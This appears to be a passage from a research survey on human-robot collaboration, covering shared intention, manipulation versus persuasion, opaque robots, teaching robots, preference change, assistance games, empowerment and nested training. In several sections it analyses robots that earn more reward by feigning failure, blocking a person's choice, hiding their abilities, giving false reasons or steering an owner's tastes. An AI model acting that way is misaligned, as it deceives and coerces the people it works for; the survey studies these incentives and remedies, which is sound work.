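Computer scientists have written similar conditions into specifications for artificial agents. *Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) describes Kate and Dan making dinner. Kate makes the appetiser, Dan makes lasagne, and they make the dessert together. Neither needs to know every detail of the other's dish, but if they will both need the same pan at the same time, they have to notice and talk about it. To have a collaborative plan, they must share at least an outline of how to make the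 dinner, and both know that they share it. Each must also intend the dinner to happen and the other to succeed with their part.

A best response meets some of these conditions and has no way of representing others.

| Condition for acting together | What a best response provides |
|---|---|
| Both intend the joint activity | With a shared reward, the robot has the same standard of success as the human |
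| Each intends it to happen partly through the other's intention | Nothing, because only the probability of the human's action enters the calculation |
| Their plans fit together and they respond to each other | The robot fits its actions to the human's, whether or not the human can do the same |
| Each continues if the other does | The robot continues or stops, depending on which earns more |
| All this is out in the open | Nothing, unless openness raises the reward |
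| Each helps the other | The robot helps when this raises the reward by more than it costs |

Suppose the human's grip on the table starts to slip on the way to door B, where success earns a reward of 10. Stopping to help reduces the robot's reward by 1. If helping raises the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.8, the expected reward from success rises by 2, so the robot helps. If helping raises the chance only to 0.65, the expected reward rises by 0.5, so the robot carries on and lets the human struggle. This robot passes Bratman's weak test because it helps in some circumstances, but it isn't committed to its partner in any further sense.

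Blocking door A clearly fails the second condition, for the same reason as the car boot. Feigning is a harder case, because the human who falls for the trick still intends to carry the table out with the robot, and their plans fit together. Bratman doesn't assume that deception makes a shared intention impossible, since he mentions shared intentions that arise from serious deception as a difficulty for the idea that partners always have obligations to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, however, suggests that an activity may no longer count as shared if one participant's motive is too manipulative. On either view, the feigning robot has led its partner to agree to the plan for a false reason.

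Defenders can reply that Bratman offers sufficient conditions, not necessary ones, and allows that other mechanisms may serve the same function. A robot that keeps its actions compatible with the human's and often helps serves much of that function, however it calculates what to do. Many encounters also require less than acting together. Bratman borrows an example from Margaret Gilbert, in which people walk alongside each other on a crowded pavement without colliding. They respond to one another in complicated ways, but they aren't walking together and don't need to. An autonomous car among human drivers is in much the same position.

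This defence works well for the car but is weaker for a robot that carries furniture or assembles parts with someone, because the robot will cooperate only while cooperation earns it the most reward. Grosz and Kraus argue that designers have to build the ability to collaborate into an agent from the start and can't patch it on later. As evidence that explicit models of intention are useful in practice, they cite work by Jennings, who adapted a formal theory of teamwork by Cohen and others for industrial systems with several agents.

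### Manipulation, persuasion and guidance

*Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale, 2025) reviews 43 publications, mostly about robots in healthcare, education and private homes. It summarises the concern about manipulation as a robot's ability to influence the user and to lie. Lying is a clear case of manipulation, but influence is too broad a category because it includes explaining why door B is better.

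A narrower definition works better for robots that plan around people's reactions. A robot manipulates someone if it chooses an action to influence what they do, and the action works only if they don't understand what the robot is doing. *Persuasion* gives the person reasons they can check and reject. *Guidance* makes one option easier or more noticeable, and would still work if the person knew about it. *Coercion* removes the other options or makes them much worse for the person.

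| What the robot does | Does it work if the human understands it? | Can the human still choose otherwise? | Kind of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains truthfully why B is better | Yes | Yes | Persuasion |
| Covers part of a mug's handle so that the rim is easier to take | Yes | Yes, with some discomfort | Guidance |
| Feigns a failed attempt at A | No | Yes | Manipulation |
| Stands in front of A | Yes | No | Coercion |

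We can apply the definition without assuming that a robot has intentions in the human sense, by asking whether the planner would still choose the action if it had no effect on the human. Suppose the human went to B with probability 0.3 whatever the robot did. Feigning would then earn 3 − 1 = 2 and doing nothing would earn 3, so the robot feigns only because of the reaction it predicts. The same is true of explaining, which also lowers the robot's reward by 1, so this test can't identify manipulation unless we also ask whether the human understands.

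By this test, the table-clearing robot didn't manipulate people, because they would have learned just as much if they had known it was failing on purpose. The drone that sometimes gave way early and sometimes late was closer to manipulation, because its method depended on people remaining unsure of what it would do, although nobody told the participants anything false.

A robot can also manipulate its teammate with true statements. If it says that B is wider but leaves out that the steps outside are icy, its advice may work only until the human looks outside. Designers would therefore have to check what the robot omits, as well as whether each statement is true.

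#### Robots and personal autonomy

A physical robot may be better placed to influence people than a program on a screen. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 65 studies which found that people generally viewed physical robots more favourably than virtual ones. In healthcare, people followed instructions from robots more readily than from tablets. But the evidence on trust is mixed. One study found no significant difference in trust between a robot and its virtual version, and another found none between a robot and a smart speaker.

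Andriella and colleagues argue that people may interpret a robot's personalised behaviour as deliberate or caring, and so become more open to its influence. This is plausible, but their evidence mostly compares robots with screens and speakers. We can infer little from it about how people respond to a robot that has computed which of its actions will change their behaviour.

Their distinction between customisation and adaptation applies more directly to the two-step method. With customisation, the user chooses the settings, so they know what has changed. This takes effort and puts people with less time or technical confidence at a disadvantage. With adaptation, the robot changes its own behaviour based on what it observes. A robot that infers whether its partner is a "safe" or an "efficient" worker adapts without asking, and the worker may not know it has categorised them. Designers can have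 the robot ask for confirmation at important points. This gives the worker more control but slows the robot down, and people's answers may be inconsistent.

#### The defence of influence

Robots influence people whatever their designers do, and some of that influence serves the person's own goals. The robot that covered part of the mug's handle reduced the person's total discomfort, and most people would probably accept this if they knew the reason. A rule against all influence would be impossible to follow and would forbid this kind of help.

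Defenders can also argue that a better model will often favour honest influence, because the human may know something that the robot doesn't. Suppose that on one day in five, the human has noticed ice on the steps outside B. If the pair go that way, somebody falls, and the reward is −20. If blocking A always gets the human to B, it earns

*0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) − 0.5 = 3.5*

on average. Now suppose the robot explains its choice instead. The human agrees on the days without ice. On the other days they mention the ice, and the pair go through A for a reward of 6. Explaining then earns

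*0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 − 1 = 8.2*

The explanation is worth more because it gives the human a chance to object. But this holds only if the robot's model allows that the human may have such knowledge and the objection is relevant to the robot's reward. If the human prefers A for a reason the reward function leaves out, the robot gains nothing by hearing it.

### Showing and hiding what the robot can do

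People can coordinate with a robot more easily if they can tell early what it is going to do. Suppose two blocks stand side by side and a robot arm moves toward the left one by the shortest path. A person watching may not know which block it is reaching for until the hand is almost there. With *legible* motion, which Dragan and colleagues described in 2013, the arm swings out to the left first, so its goal becomes clear sooner.

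The person works out the goal from the robot's first movements, much as a robot can tell which meal a cook wants from their choice of pan or muffin tin.

But the swing takes time. Say the direct reach takes 2 seconds and reveals the goal after 1.5, while the legible reach takes 2.4 seconds and reveals it after 0.8. If the person needs 2 seconds after that for their part of the job, the team finishes in 3.5 seconds with the direct reach and 2.8 with the legible one. If the person needs only half a second, the direct reach is faster, at 2 seconds compared with 2.4.

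#### When hiding is optimal

A robot with an ordinary reward function will reveal its goals or abilities only if doing so raises the team's score. Whether this is a fault depends partly on whether the person is worse off for not knowing them. Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey, in *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?*, show that hiding information can sometimes be best for both the robot and the person, even when they share a reward.

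In their model, both parties know the task, but only the robot knows its own type, such as whether it can lift large blocks. The human has a belief about the type and updates it after each robot action. The value of a state *s* with belief *b* is

*V(s, b) = r(s) + max Σ_i b(θ_i) × V(s′_i, b′_i)*

where *r(s)* is the immediate reward, and *s′_i* and *b′_i* are the next state and belief if the robot is of type *θ_i*. The maximum is over the human's action and the action of each type of robot. The human has to choose one action without knowing the type, but each type of robot can act differently.

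The robot is *fully opaque* if the human ends up with the same belief whichever type the robot is, no matter what the human does. It is *rationally opaque* if this holds whenever the human acts optimally.

In the simplest example, the team starts at 0.6 on a line from 0 to 2 and has five steps. Finishing at 0 earns 1, and finishing at 2 earns 2. At each step, the human can move the team by 0.2 in either direction or do nothing. A capable robot can add 0.1 in either direction, but a "confused" robot can only move 0.1 to the left. The human thinks there is a 20% chance that the robot is capable.

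If both parties knew that the robot was capable, they would go right and earn 2. Since the human doesn't know, the optimal plan is for both types of robot to go left, which earns 1. Neither type reveals itself, even if the human acts at random. If the team starts at 1.0 instead, the robot is only rationally opaque. An optimal human still goes left, but if the human pushes right, a capable robot will change direction and help, which reveals that it is capable.

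The first result depends on the human learning slowly. Someone who could identify the robot from its first action should begin by pushing right. If the robot was capable, the team would still have time to reach 2, and if it was confused, they could turn back and still reach 0. This would earn an average of 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, more than going left from the start. In the researchers' simulations, opaque behaviour was likewise optimal from more starting points when the task was short and the human learned slowly. With very few steps, it was sometimes optimal even with an ideal learner.

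The example also shows a drawback that the reward leaves out. The human takes each move to the left as a sign that the robot is confused, so they end up assigning zero probability to the robot being capable, even when it is. This false belief doesn't affect the score because the game is over. It could matter the next day, if the human decides not to ask that robot for help with a heavy block.

#### Tests with people

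Sagheb and colleagues compared opaque robots with transparent ones, which earned a bonus for revealing their type. In an online study, 30 people each shared control of a simulated car with the robots for three steps at a time. Scores were significantly higher with the opaque robot overall, as well as for passing another car and for turning, but not for parking.

In a second study, 13 people built towers with a robot arm. The pair gained 0.5 points when they picked matching blocks, lost 0.5 when they didn't, and gained another 0.1 for each taller block. After each tower, people guessed which type of robot they had worked with. They were right 75% of the time with the transparent robot and 48% of the time, about chance, with the opaque one. Yet they scored significantly higher with the opaque robot (*p* < 0.001).

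Sagheb and colleagues suggest that the opaque robot was easier to work with because both types of robot picked the same block, so people could predict its choice without knowing its type. In this task, knowing what the robot would do next helped people more than knowing what it was capable of. A task that rewards people for matching the robot's choices favours this kind of robot.

Neither study found a significant difference in which robot people preferred. This somewhat supports the view that people don't mind an opaque partner, but the samples were small and nothing important depended on what the robot hid. In the tower study, the researchers never told participants which type of robot they had worked with, so people who had guessed wrong had no way of finding out.

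The studies provide good evidence against rewarding robots for revealing information in every short task. They don't show that robots need to keep their abilities secret, because the robots could communicate only through their choice of action. A label such as "This arm can lift only small blocks" would have revealed the robot's type without changing its movements. Abbo and colleagues include this kind of openness in their list of values, saying that robots should inform people about what they can do. Designers can provide this information before the task begins, so the robot doesn't have to choose between openness and speed.

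### Help that prevents learning

A robot that does most of a job well may leave its partner with no reason to learn how to do it. In the door game, the robot can raise the score by adapting to the human's habits, but the human may later have to move furniture with somebody else.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *COACH*, studied this problem in Overcooked and with a physical robot. They divided each task into two skills, such as filling the pots and serving the soup, and used a standard formula from educational testing:

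*P(k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α_k − β_k)))*

Here *P(k)* is the probability that the student has mastered skill *k*, *α_k* is the student's proficiency and *β_k* is the skill's difficulty. For a skill of difficulty 1, the probability is 0.27 at proficiency 0 and 0.50 at proficiency 1.

The robot teacher can't observe the student's proficiency directly, so it estimates it from performance. It then chooses the skill for which it expects the largest increase in *P(k)*. While the student practises that skill, the robot helps with the rest of the task. A fully assisting robot instead maximised the score given the student's initial ability, which made it close to a best response to a partner who never learns.

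Twenty people each played five training games of Overcooked with a teaching robot, a fully assisting robot or one that acted at random, then a final game with an unfamiliar simulated partner. In the final game, the teaching robot's group scored significantly higher than the fully assisting robot's group (one-sided *p* = 0.001). The fully assisting robot's group even did worse than the random robot's group.

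Part of the explanation is that nobody knew at the start that passing several onions across the middle counter is quicker than carrying them round it one by one. Most people in the other two groups discovered this, but only 17% of those with the fully assisting robot did, which would be one person in a group of six. People with the fully assisting robot still worked during training, earning about the same share of the team's reward as people with the teaching robot, but they seem to have had too little reason to look for a better method.

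The evidence from the physical task is weaker. Twenty-one people each held one side of a maze board while a robot held the other, and the pair tilted it to guide a ball to an exit. People improved more with the teaching robot than with the fully assisting one, but the difference was not quite significant even in a one-sided test (*p* = 0.069). Leaving people to struggle also has risks. One person whose robot chose skills at random said it was too hard when the robot led, and gave up.

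Defenders can reply that people don't always want to learn. Somebody who moves house once in ten years may just want the table in the van. If the person's skill does matter to the team, a robot that plans far enough ahead will teach them anyway. Suppose teaching lowers the team's reward by 3 points a day for five days, then leaves it 2 points a day higher than it would have been without teaching. The team makes up the loss seven and a half days after the teaching ends, so without discounting, the robot should teach any partner who will stay longer than that.

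This reply doesn't help people who leave sooner. Their new skill may be useful for years, but the robot gets no reward for it. Yu and colleagues measured a benefit of this kind by testing people with a new partner. Their teaching robot also shows how the method can be repaired from within. It still plans with a model of a person, but its reward is the person's progress instead of the number of soups. To build it, the researchers had to divide the task into skills by hand and give the robot a good strategy to teach, which may be difficult outside a simple game.

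### Changing what people want

In the objections so far, the person's goals are fixed. But a robot that works with someone for months may change those goals. If its reward depends on how the person reacts, it may get more reward by making the person easier to please.

A hypothetical kitchen robot gets more reward when its owner seems satisfied after a meal. The owner likes trying new recipes, but the robot is clumsy with them and quick with familiar ones. It can do its best with the new recipes, or it can be so slow with them that the owner gradually loses interest and comes to enjoy the familiar meals more. The table gives the value of each policy to the owner, judged by their tastes before and after such a change.

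| | Original tastes | Changed tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Robot helps with new recipes | 5 | 3 |
| Robot steers the owner towards familiar recipes | 4 | 6 |

If the robot helps with new recipes, the owner keeps their original tastes and the robot scores 5. If it steers the owner, their tastes change and it scores 6. A robot that maximises the owner's eventual satisfaction will therefore steer the owner, even though this is the worse policy by their original tastes. The robot has correctly predicted what the owner will want, and the owner may not complain, because by their new tastes the robot did the right thing.

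Asking the owner to choose the settings helps only if the robot asks before their tastes change. After that, they will probably choose the familiar recipes. Abbo and colleagues also warn that users may come to depend on a robot emotionally or physically. Such users may find it harder to reject the preferences they have acquired from using it.

Defenders can answer that human partners change each other's tastes all the time, often for the better. People learn to like a sport because a friend plays it, and nobody thinks the friend should have preserved their indifference. Designers could score the robot only by the owner's initial tastes, which would lead it to help with the new recipes. But the same rule would give no credit to a robot that patiently helped someone discover that they enjoy cooking.

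How a preference changed may be a better guide than whether it changed. Suppose the robot openly suggests a familiar recipe, the owner tries it and likes it, and the robot remains just as willing to help with new ones. The owner could learn all of this without feeling cheated. The robot that was slow on purpose would have trouble explaining its slowness to the owner, and its plan would probably fail if it did. Designers could therefore apply the same test to changed tastes as to the feigned failure at door A, but the robot's reward would have to depend on how the owner came to like the familiar meals as well as how satisfied they are.

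## Changing the objective or solving for both agents together

If designers want a robot's reward to depend on how it gets its results, the smallest change keeps both steps of the method and adds terms or rules. Larger changes let the person refuse, make the robot uncertain about what the person wants, or replace the task reward.

### Extra terms and rules

In the door game, penalties of just over 2 for blocking and 1 for feigning were enough to make explaining the robot's best policy, but they were no longer enough when the stakes rose. An outright ban works at any stakes, but it covers only what the designers described. For example, a robot that may not stand in front of A can still leave a box there. A ban on everything that makes an option harder for the person would also rule out covering part of a mug's handle, which saved the person discomfort.

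Designers could instead limit how far the robot may shift the human's behaviour by any means. The human goes to B with probability 0.3 if the robot does nothing. Explaining raises this by 0.5, feigning by 0.6 and blocking by 0.65, so a limit of 0.55 allows only explaining. This works only because explaining is the least effective of the three. An explanation that always worked would raise the probability by 0.7, so the limit would forbid it while still allowing a trick that raised the probability by less than 0.55.

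#### Staying close to human behaviour

*Human-regularised* learning makes the robot pay for acting in ways that people rarely do. Let *τ(a)* be the probability that a person in the robot's position would take action *a*, estimated from recordings, and *Q(a)* the action's expected reward. The robot maximises

*Σ_a π(a) × Q(a) − λ × KL(π ‖ τ)*

where the second term measures how far its policy *π* is from the human one. The solution is

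*π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)*

The larger *λ* is, the more the robot imitates people rather than maximising reward. Researchers have used this approach in Diplomacy, a board game in which players form and break alliances, where a program has to cooperate with people who expect it to follow human conventions.

Suppose people in the robot's position explain 80% of the time, go along with the human to A 15%, block 4% and feign 1%. With *λ* = 2 and the rewards from the door game, the robot explains on 83% of trips and blocks on 11%. If the table is worth 100 at door B instead of 10, it blocks on 98% of trips. Penalties had the same weakness. The robot also imitates whatever people do, and recordings of Diplomacy players include many broken promises.

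There is good evidence that this approach models people well. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) compared models of people building houses in Minecraft. After 20 minutes, people working alone had finished 95% of a house on average, a clone of their play had finished 71%, and a planner that stayed close to the clone's behaviour had finished 91%. The planner predicted individual actions almost as well as the clone did, and far better than models that only maximised reward.

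#### Learned social norms

Designers can look for the rules that make human interactions go well instead of copying people's actions. Yang, Liu and colleagues did this in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination* (July 2026), using a game in which a pedestrian and a car approach the same crossing. Each player started with 50 points, lost points for changing speed, and gained 50 points by crossing first. A collision replaced their scores with −100 points for the driver and −150 for the pedestrian.

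The researchers recorded 3,456 games among 96 people and compared the games with high combined scores to those with low ones. In the high-scoring games, it became clear early who would cross first. One player pressed ahead while the other yielded, and the player with the better starting position or speed usually went first.

The researchers measured the first of these with a neural network that predicted the probabilities of three outcomes: the pedestrian goes first, the car goes first, or they collide. Lower entropy in this prediction meant a clearer outcome. For the second, they expressed how much each player favoured the other's progress as an angle, from 0° for pure self-interest to 90° for pure altruism. In good games the two angles added up to about 90°.

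The researchers wrote these norms into a language model's instructions, then trained a small, fast network to copy its decisions. Twenty-four new people played with this network and three others. Pairs that included the norm-following agent scored nearly four times as much as pairs with an agent that had only the rules of the game, and 43% more than human pairs had. The norm-following agent also beat an agent told to put avoiding collisions first by 12%, which is a fairer comparison. The participants believed they were playing under the same arrangement as the earlier human pairs, so the study doesn't show how people treat a car they know is automated.

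The norms can also serve as reward terms. In a separate test, the researchers trained an agent with the reward

*r_new = r_task + 0.01 × ΔW / 100 − 0.01 × max(0, E − 5.27) − 0.02 × |S − 90| / 90*

where *ΔW* is the change in both players' expected scores combined, *E* is the entropy added up over the game so far, and *S* is the sum of the two angles. The estimated collision probability settled at about 0.05, compared with 0.15 for an agent trained on the task alone. But the researchers also doubled the weight on collision risk for the new agent, so the norms may not account for the whole difference. This agent played only with other programs.

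The entropy term would discourage the drone that kept people guessing, but it would not discourage blocking. A robot standing in front of door A makes the outcome very predictable, and the human who gives in takes the yielding role in the pair. With the third norm, the researchers encouraged the car to be more assertive because a collision would harm it less. People may well behave this way, but a designer might not want a robot to press ahead because the other party would be hurt more.

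All these additions require somebody to decide in advance what counts as bad. For penalties and bans, the designers list the means to be discouraged or forbidden. For a limit on influence, they choose how to measure it and what to assume the person would have done otherwise. Human-regularised learning takes its standard from the people in the recordings, while Yang and colleagues took theirs from the combined score, counting an interaction as good if it earned many points. These additions leave any means that nobody listed, recorded or measured as acceptable as before.

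### Advice the person can refuse

A robot that can only make suggestions has no way to block a door. Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, which they presented at the AAMAS conference, study an assistant of this kind. At each step it suggests an action. The user accepts with probability *α*, and otherwise does what they would have done alone:

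*π_α(a) = α × π_suggest(a) + (1 − α) × π_user(a)*

The best advice depends on what happens when the user refuses it. In the paper's example, going left at the start earns 0.5 and ends the task. Going right leads to a second choice, where right earns 1 and left loses 1. A user on their own goes left at the start, but would pick at random if they reached the second choice.

The best possible play is right twice, so an assistant that looks only at the task suggests right both times. The user then earns

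*(1 − α) / 2 + α²*

on average, because with probability *α* they accept the first suggestion, and they earn 1 only if they accept the second as well. (If they refuse it, their random choice is worth zero on average.) When *α* is 0.25, this comes to 0.44, less than the user would earn alone. Correct advice does harm here whenever the user accepts it less than half the time, because it leads them to a place where they need further advice and may not take it.

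The assistant should therefore treat the user's refusals and habits as part of the environment and compute the best suggestions for that user. By Dieckow and Murena's lemma, a user who gets such advice does no worse in any state than they would alone. This is because at least one available action is worth no less than the average of what the user would do in that state. If the assistant suggests that action, the user can accept it and do at least as well, or refuse it and act as they would have alone.

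The lemma assumes that the assistant knows the user's policy and how likely the user is to accept each suggestion. With a stranger, the assistant has to estimate both from the user's behaviour, and the guarantee no longer holds. Nobody has yet tested the method with people. In tests with simulated users on a small grid, performance fell most when the assistant greatly overestimated how often the user would accept its suggestions. When users accepted no more than 30% of suggestions, an assistant that learned about the user during play still did significantly better than one that always suggested the task's best action. When users grew less willing to listen over time and the assistant could stay silent, it saved its suggestions for critical moments.

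The guarantee also covers only the reward the designers wrote down. The simulated users liked some landmarks and avoided others, and the method treats these preferences as flaws in their play. If a real person avoids a place for a good reason, the assistant may steer them through it, and the method would score that as an improvement. A right to refuse also doesn't prevent deception. If the assistant can give reasons, and false ones make acceptance more likely, its best response will include false reasons.

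### Making the reward uncertain

The remedies so far keep a reward that the designers chose. In an *assistance game*, the robot's reward is whatever the human wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines this as a game with a shared reward *R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)*, where *θ* describes the human's preferences and does not change. The human observes *θ*, but the robot does not, so it starts with a probability for each possible *θ* and learns more from the human's actions.

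Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that inverse reinforcement learning from an expert, followed by a best response, is not optimal in general, because a person who knows that the robot is learning should not behave like an expert.

#### Paperclips and staples

In the paper's example, a human and a robot make office supplies. The human goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth *θ* to the human and a staple is worth 1 − *θ*. The robot considers every *θ* between 0 and 1 equally likely.

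An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples if *θ* is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. They make one of each only if *θ* is exactly 0.5. A robot that expects this behaviour responds to two staples by making 90 more, and to one of each by making 50 of each.

When *θ* is 0.49, the human prefers staples very slightly. If they act as an expert, they make two staples, worth 1.02, and the robot makes 90 staples, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If they make one of each instead, their own items are worth 1.00, which is 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

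Making one of each is better than making staples whenever

*1 + 50 > 92 × (1 − θ)*

which means that *θ* is above 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, it is better than making paperclips if *θ* is below 51/92, or about 0.554. The human's best response to the robot is therefore to make one of each throughout this range, and the expert's policy is not a best response to the robot that learns from experts. The robot doesn't need to change its actions, since *θ* averages 0.5 over the range and 50 of each is still right.

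Averaged over all values of *θ*, the total rises only slightly in this example, from 69 to about 69.3. The improvement can be larger in bigger tasks. The researchers simulated people steering a robot around a map, using 500 different sets of preferences. Demonstrations designed to teach led to significantly better robot behaviour than expert ones on every measure. The demonstrations were computed, so the results show what a good teacher could achieve rather than what untrained people do.

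A robot can also use a *pedagogic* human model, which assumes that the person is choosing demonstrations to teach. But the person may not be teaching. In the earlier example of a map with two valuable spots, the expert went only to the nearer one, and a robot using the pedagogic model would wrongly conclude that the other had little value.

#### Solving for both agents

The optimal pair of policies comes from solving for human and robot together. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this also reduces to a problem with one decision-maker, but not the problem that the two-step method solves. The decision-maker is an imaginary coordinator who sees everything that both parties can see but doesn't know *θ*. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that says what to do for each possible *θ*. The hidden state consists only of the situation and *θ*, so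 the optimal policies depend on the past only through the current situation and the robot's current belief about *θ*.

This makes the problem much easier than the general case of two agents with private information, which is NEXP-hard. It can still be enormous, because the coordinator chooses among rules rather than actions. If we round *θ* to the nearest hundredth, there are 101 values, and a human with three actions has 3^101 possible rules, about 1.5 × 10^48.

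A more basic problem is that solving for both agents together assumes the human can be programmed to follow the solution. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call that assumption "clearly infeasible in reality", and leave open how two independent agents would arrive at compatible policies. The same difficulty led researchers to split the problem into modelling the teammate and then acting optimally.

#### AssistanceZero

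Laidlaw and colleagues made a large assistance game practical by going back to a fixed human model. In their version of Minecraft, a person builds a house from a plan the assistant can't see. There are more than 10^400 possible houses, whereas earlier studies had fewer than 20 possible goals. A correct block earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, regardless of who places or removes it.

With a fixed human model, the assistant faces a single-agent problem with a hidden goal, much like the robot with a worker of unknown type. An assistant trained with standard reinforcement learning placed many wrong blocks early in training and learned to build almost nothing. Even the best of several improved versions contributed only 7% of the house.

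AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. One neural network predicts the finished house and the human's next action, suggests moves for the assistant, and estimates how well the game will go. Monte Carlo tree search uses these predictions to choose a move. During training, the network learns to predict what happened and to imitate the search. The assistant built 27% of the house, and with its help the human model placed or broke blocks 158 times instead of 200.

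For the study with people, the researchers trained the assistant with the human-regularised planner described earlier, based on 18 recorded sessions of five people. Each participant built the same house several times, alone and with different assistants. Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human assistant and 1.7 for a program trained to imitate one. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They liked that it learned from corrections. If they removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed the others.

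This is good evidence that a robot can be useful without being told the goal. The comparison with imitation is less conclusive, because the imitation program learned to assist from the same small set of recordings.

#### Whether the means matter now

An assistance game removes one incentive to deceive. A robot rewarded for a person's approval can earn more by making its work look better than it is. In an assistance game, the reward depends on *θ* and on what happened, so false approval earns the robot nothing. The hypothetical kitchen robot would also gain nothing by making its owner easier to please, provided that *θ* stands for the owner's original tastes. But because *θ* is fixed, the game cannot represent tastes that change for good reasons.

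But the earlier proof still applies, because AssistanceZero is a best response to a human model. Two policies that lead to the same houses with the same probabilities earn the same reward. How the assistant helps produce the houses affects the reward only if *θ* includes the person's preferences about that help. In Minecraft, *θ* is a blueprint, which doesn't specify how the assistant should behave towards the person.

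Uncertainty gives the robot a reason to let the person object. In the example with ice on the steps, explaining had a higher expected reward than blocking because the human might know something the robot didn't. In an assistance game, this incentive extends to any reason the human may have, as long as the list of possible *θ* includes it, but its strength depends on how unsure the robot is. Let *ε* be the probability that the human has a reason that would make the reward for door B −20. Blocking has an expected reward of 9.5 − 30*ε*, and an explanation that always works has one of 9 − 4*ε*, so the robot blocks the door once *ε* falls below about 2%.

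Small changes to the reward can also undo the benefit. While trying to improve the standard algorithm, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the assistant only for the blocks it handled itself. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant may get more reward by keeping the human from acting so that it can place the blocks itself.

### Rewarding the person's control over outcomes

A robot can also help without finding out what the person wants, by keeping as many options open for them as possible. *Empowerment* measures how much a person's actions affect what happens later. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) proposed it as an objective for assistance and tested it with people operating a simulated vehicle by remote control. Exact empowerment is hard to compute, so the paper used a rough substitute based on how widely the end states of random actions vary.

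*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) uses a version that is easier to estimate in large tasks, called *effective empowerment*:

*E = Σ_t γ^t × I(a_H; s_future | s_t)*

Here *I* is the mutual information, which measures how much the person's current action reveals about a future state. The researchers estimate it for the person's actual behaviour, using a neural network that learns which actions and later states go together, and train the robot to increase it.

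In the door game, suppose the robot can see where the human is heading and follow. The human chooses A with probability 0.7, and their choice determines which door the table goes through, so the mutual information between the choice and the door is 0.88 bits. If the robot blocks A so that the table always leaves through B, the mutual information is zero. Empowerment therefore rules out blocking without anyone having to prohibit it explicitly.

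Effective empowerment also falls when the human's behaviour becomes more predictable. If the robot explains that B is better and the human then chooses B with probability 0.8, it drops to 0.72 bits. A well-informed person who always makes the best choice appears to have no control. The original definition avoids this by measuring how much the person *could* affect the outcome if they chose differently, but it is harder to compute. Both versions also ignore how valuable the outcomes are. If the robot always goes to A, the human's choice decides whether the table goes through A or stays in the room, which also gives 0.88 bits over one step.

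The 2024 paper proves that high effective empowerment over a long horizon guarantees a certain average reward if the person is noisily rational, can eventually reach every state, and is equally likely to have any of a very broad set of goals. Most people's goals are much narrower. Someone carrying a table, for example, doesn't need a robot to preserve the option of dropping it.

The idea also works with text. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a coding assistant to complete only what is predictable, stopping after the longest continuation to which a language model assigns a high enough probability. The person doesn't have to write the routine code but still makes the design decisions. Training needs only existing human text.

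#### People the robot isn't helping

Giving one person more options can leave another with fewer. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a user, a bystander and an assistant on grids with walls and movable boxes. They trained the assistant to maximise the user's empowerment, then compared the bystander's empowerment with its level under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random.

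Depending on the conditions, the bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the generated grids. This was a side effect of the assistant moving boxes out of the user's way, which in a narrow space could put them in the bystander's way. The rate varied a lot with the assistant's objective on the same layouts, and a more capable assistant did not always do more harm. The simulated people never adapted to the assistant, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often this would happen in a real building.

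*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (August 2026) extends the approach to whole populations by combining people's power fairly across individuals and over time. Its measure can take into account what people know about the AI's actions, so hiding a plan from them could lower the score. To calculate the measure, the AI needs a model of how people behave given their goals, so the robot is still optimising against a predicted human. The measure also treats two ways of producing the same measured power as equally good.

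### Reasoning about each other's reasoning

Most of these remedies model the human as someone who doesn't consider that the robot is also learning. Nested models include this reasoning in levels. A level-0 agent considers only the task, a level-1 agent has beliefs about which level-0 partner it has, and a level-2 agent has beliefs about how a level-1 partner is reasoning about it. The formal model is an *interactive POMDP*, in which the hidden state includes the partner's beliefs as well as the situation.

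Exact solutions are infeasible to compute, so Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues approximate them in *Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming* (AAMAS 2026) by training one level at a time. They write the level-0 policies by hand, train level-1 partners with those policies, then freeze the partners and train the robot with them. This resembles training with a partner population, except that the partners still adapt to the robot during play.

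The test was a version of Overcooked with three possible recipes, in which both cooks had to contribute to the same dish and couldn't talk. The level-1 partners learned to wait and see which recipe the other cook had chosen. The robot, trained with these partners, learned to choose first. The AAMAS paper reports a success rate of 90% with eight unfamiliar simulated partners, compared with 57.5% for the next-best method.

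The longer version, *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026), adds stronger tests. With a larger set of partners, nested training raised the success rate of the researchers' own network from 63% to 82%. It also helped all five other network designs, raising one from 35% to 92%, which is good evidence that the training procedure matters more than the network. Agents that had learned together succeeded every time with their training partners but only 19% of the time with others.

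Twenty-five people also played two rounds of five dishes with the nested agent and two such rounds with PACE, an earlier adaptive method. They completed 79.6% of the dishes with the nested agent and 52.0% with PACE (*p* = 0.024). Their success rose from one dish to the next with the nested agent but stayed flat with PACE. They also rated the nested agent more adaptive.

Biswas and colleagues prove that nested training doesn't create private signals between agents, because each level learns with frozen partners who have none. The proof requires a single policy that does as well with every partner as a policy made for that partner alone. This condition is hard to meet, because a robot usually has to spend some time finding out whom it is working with.

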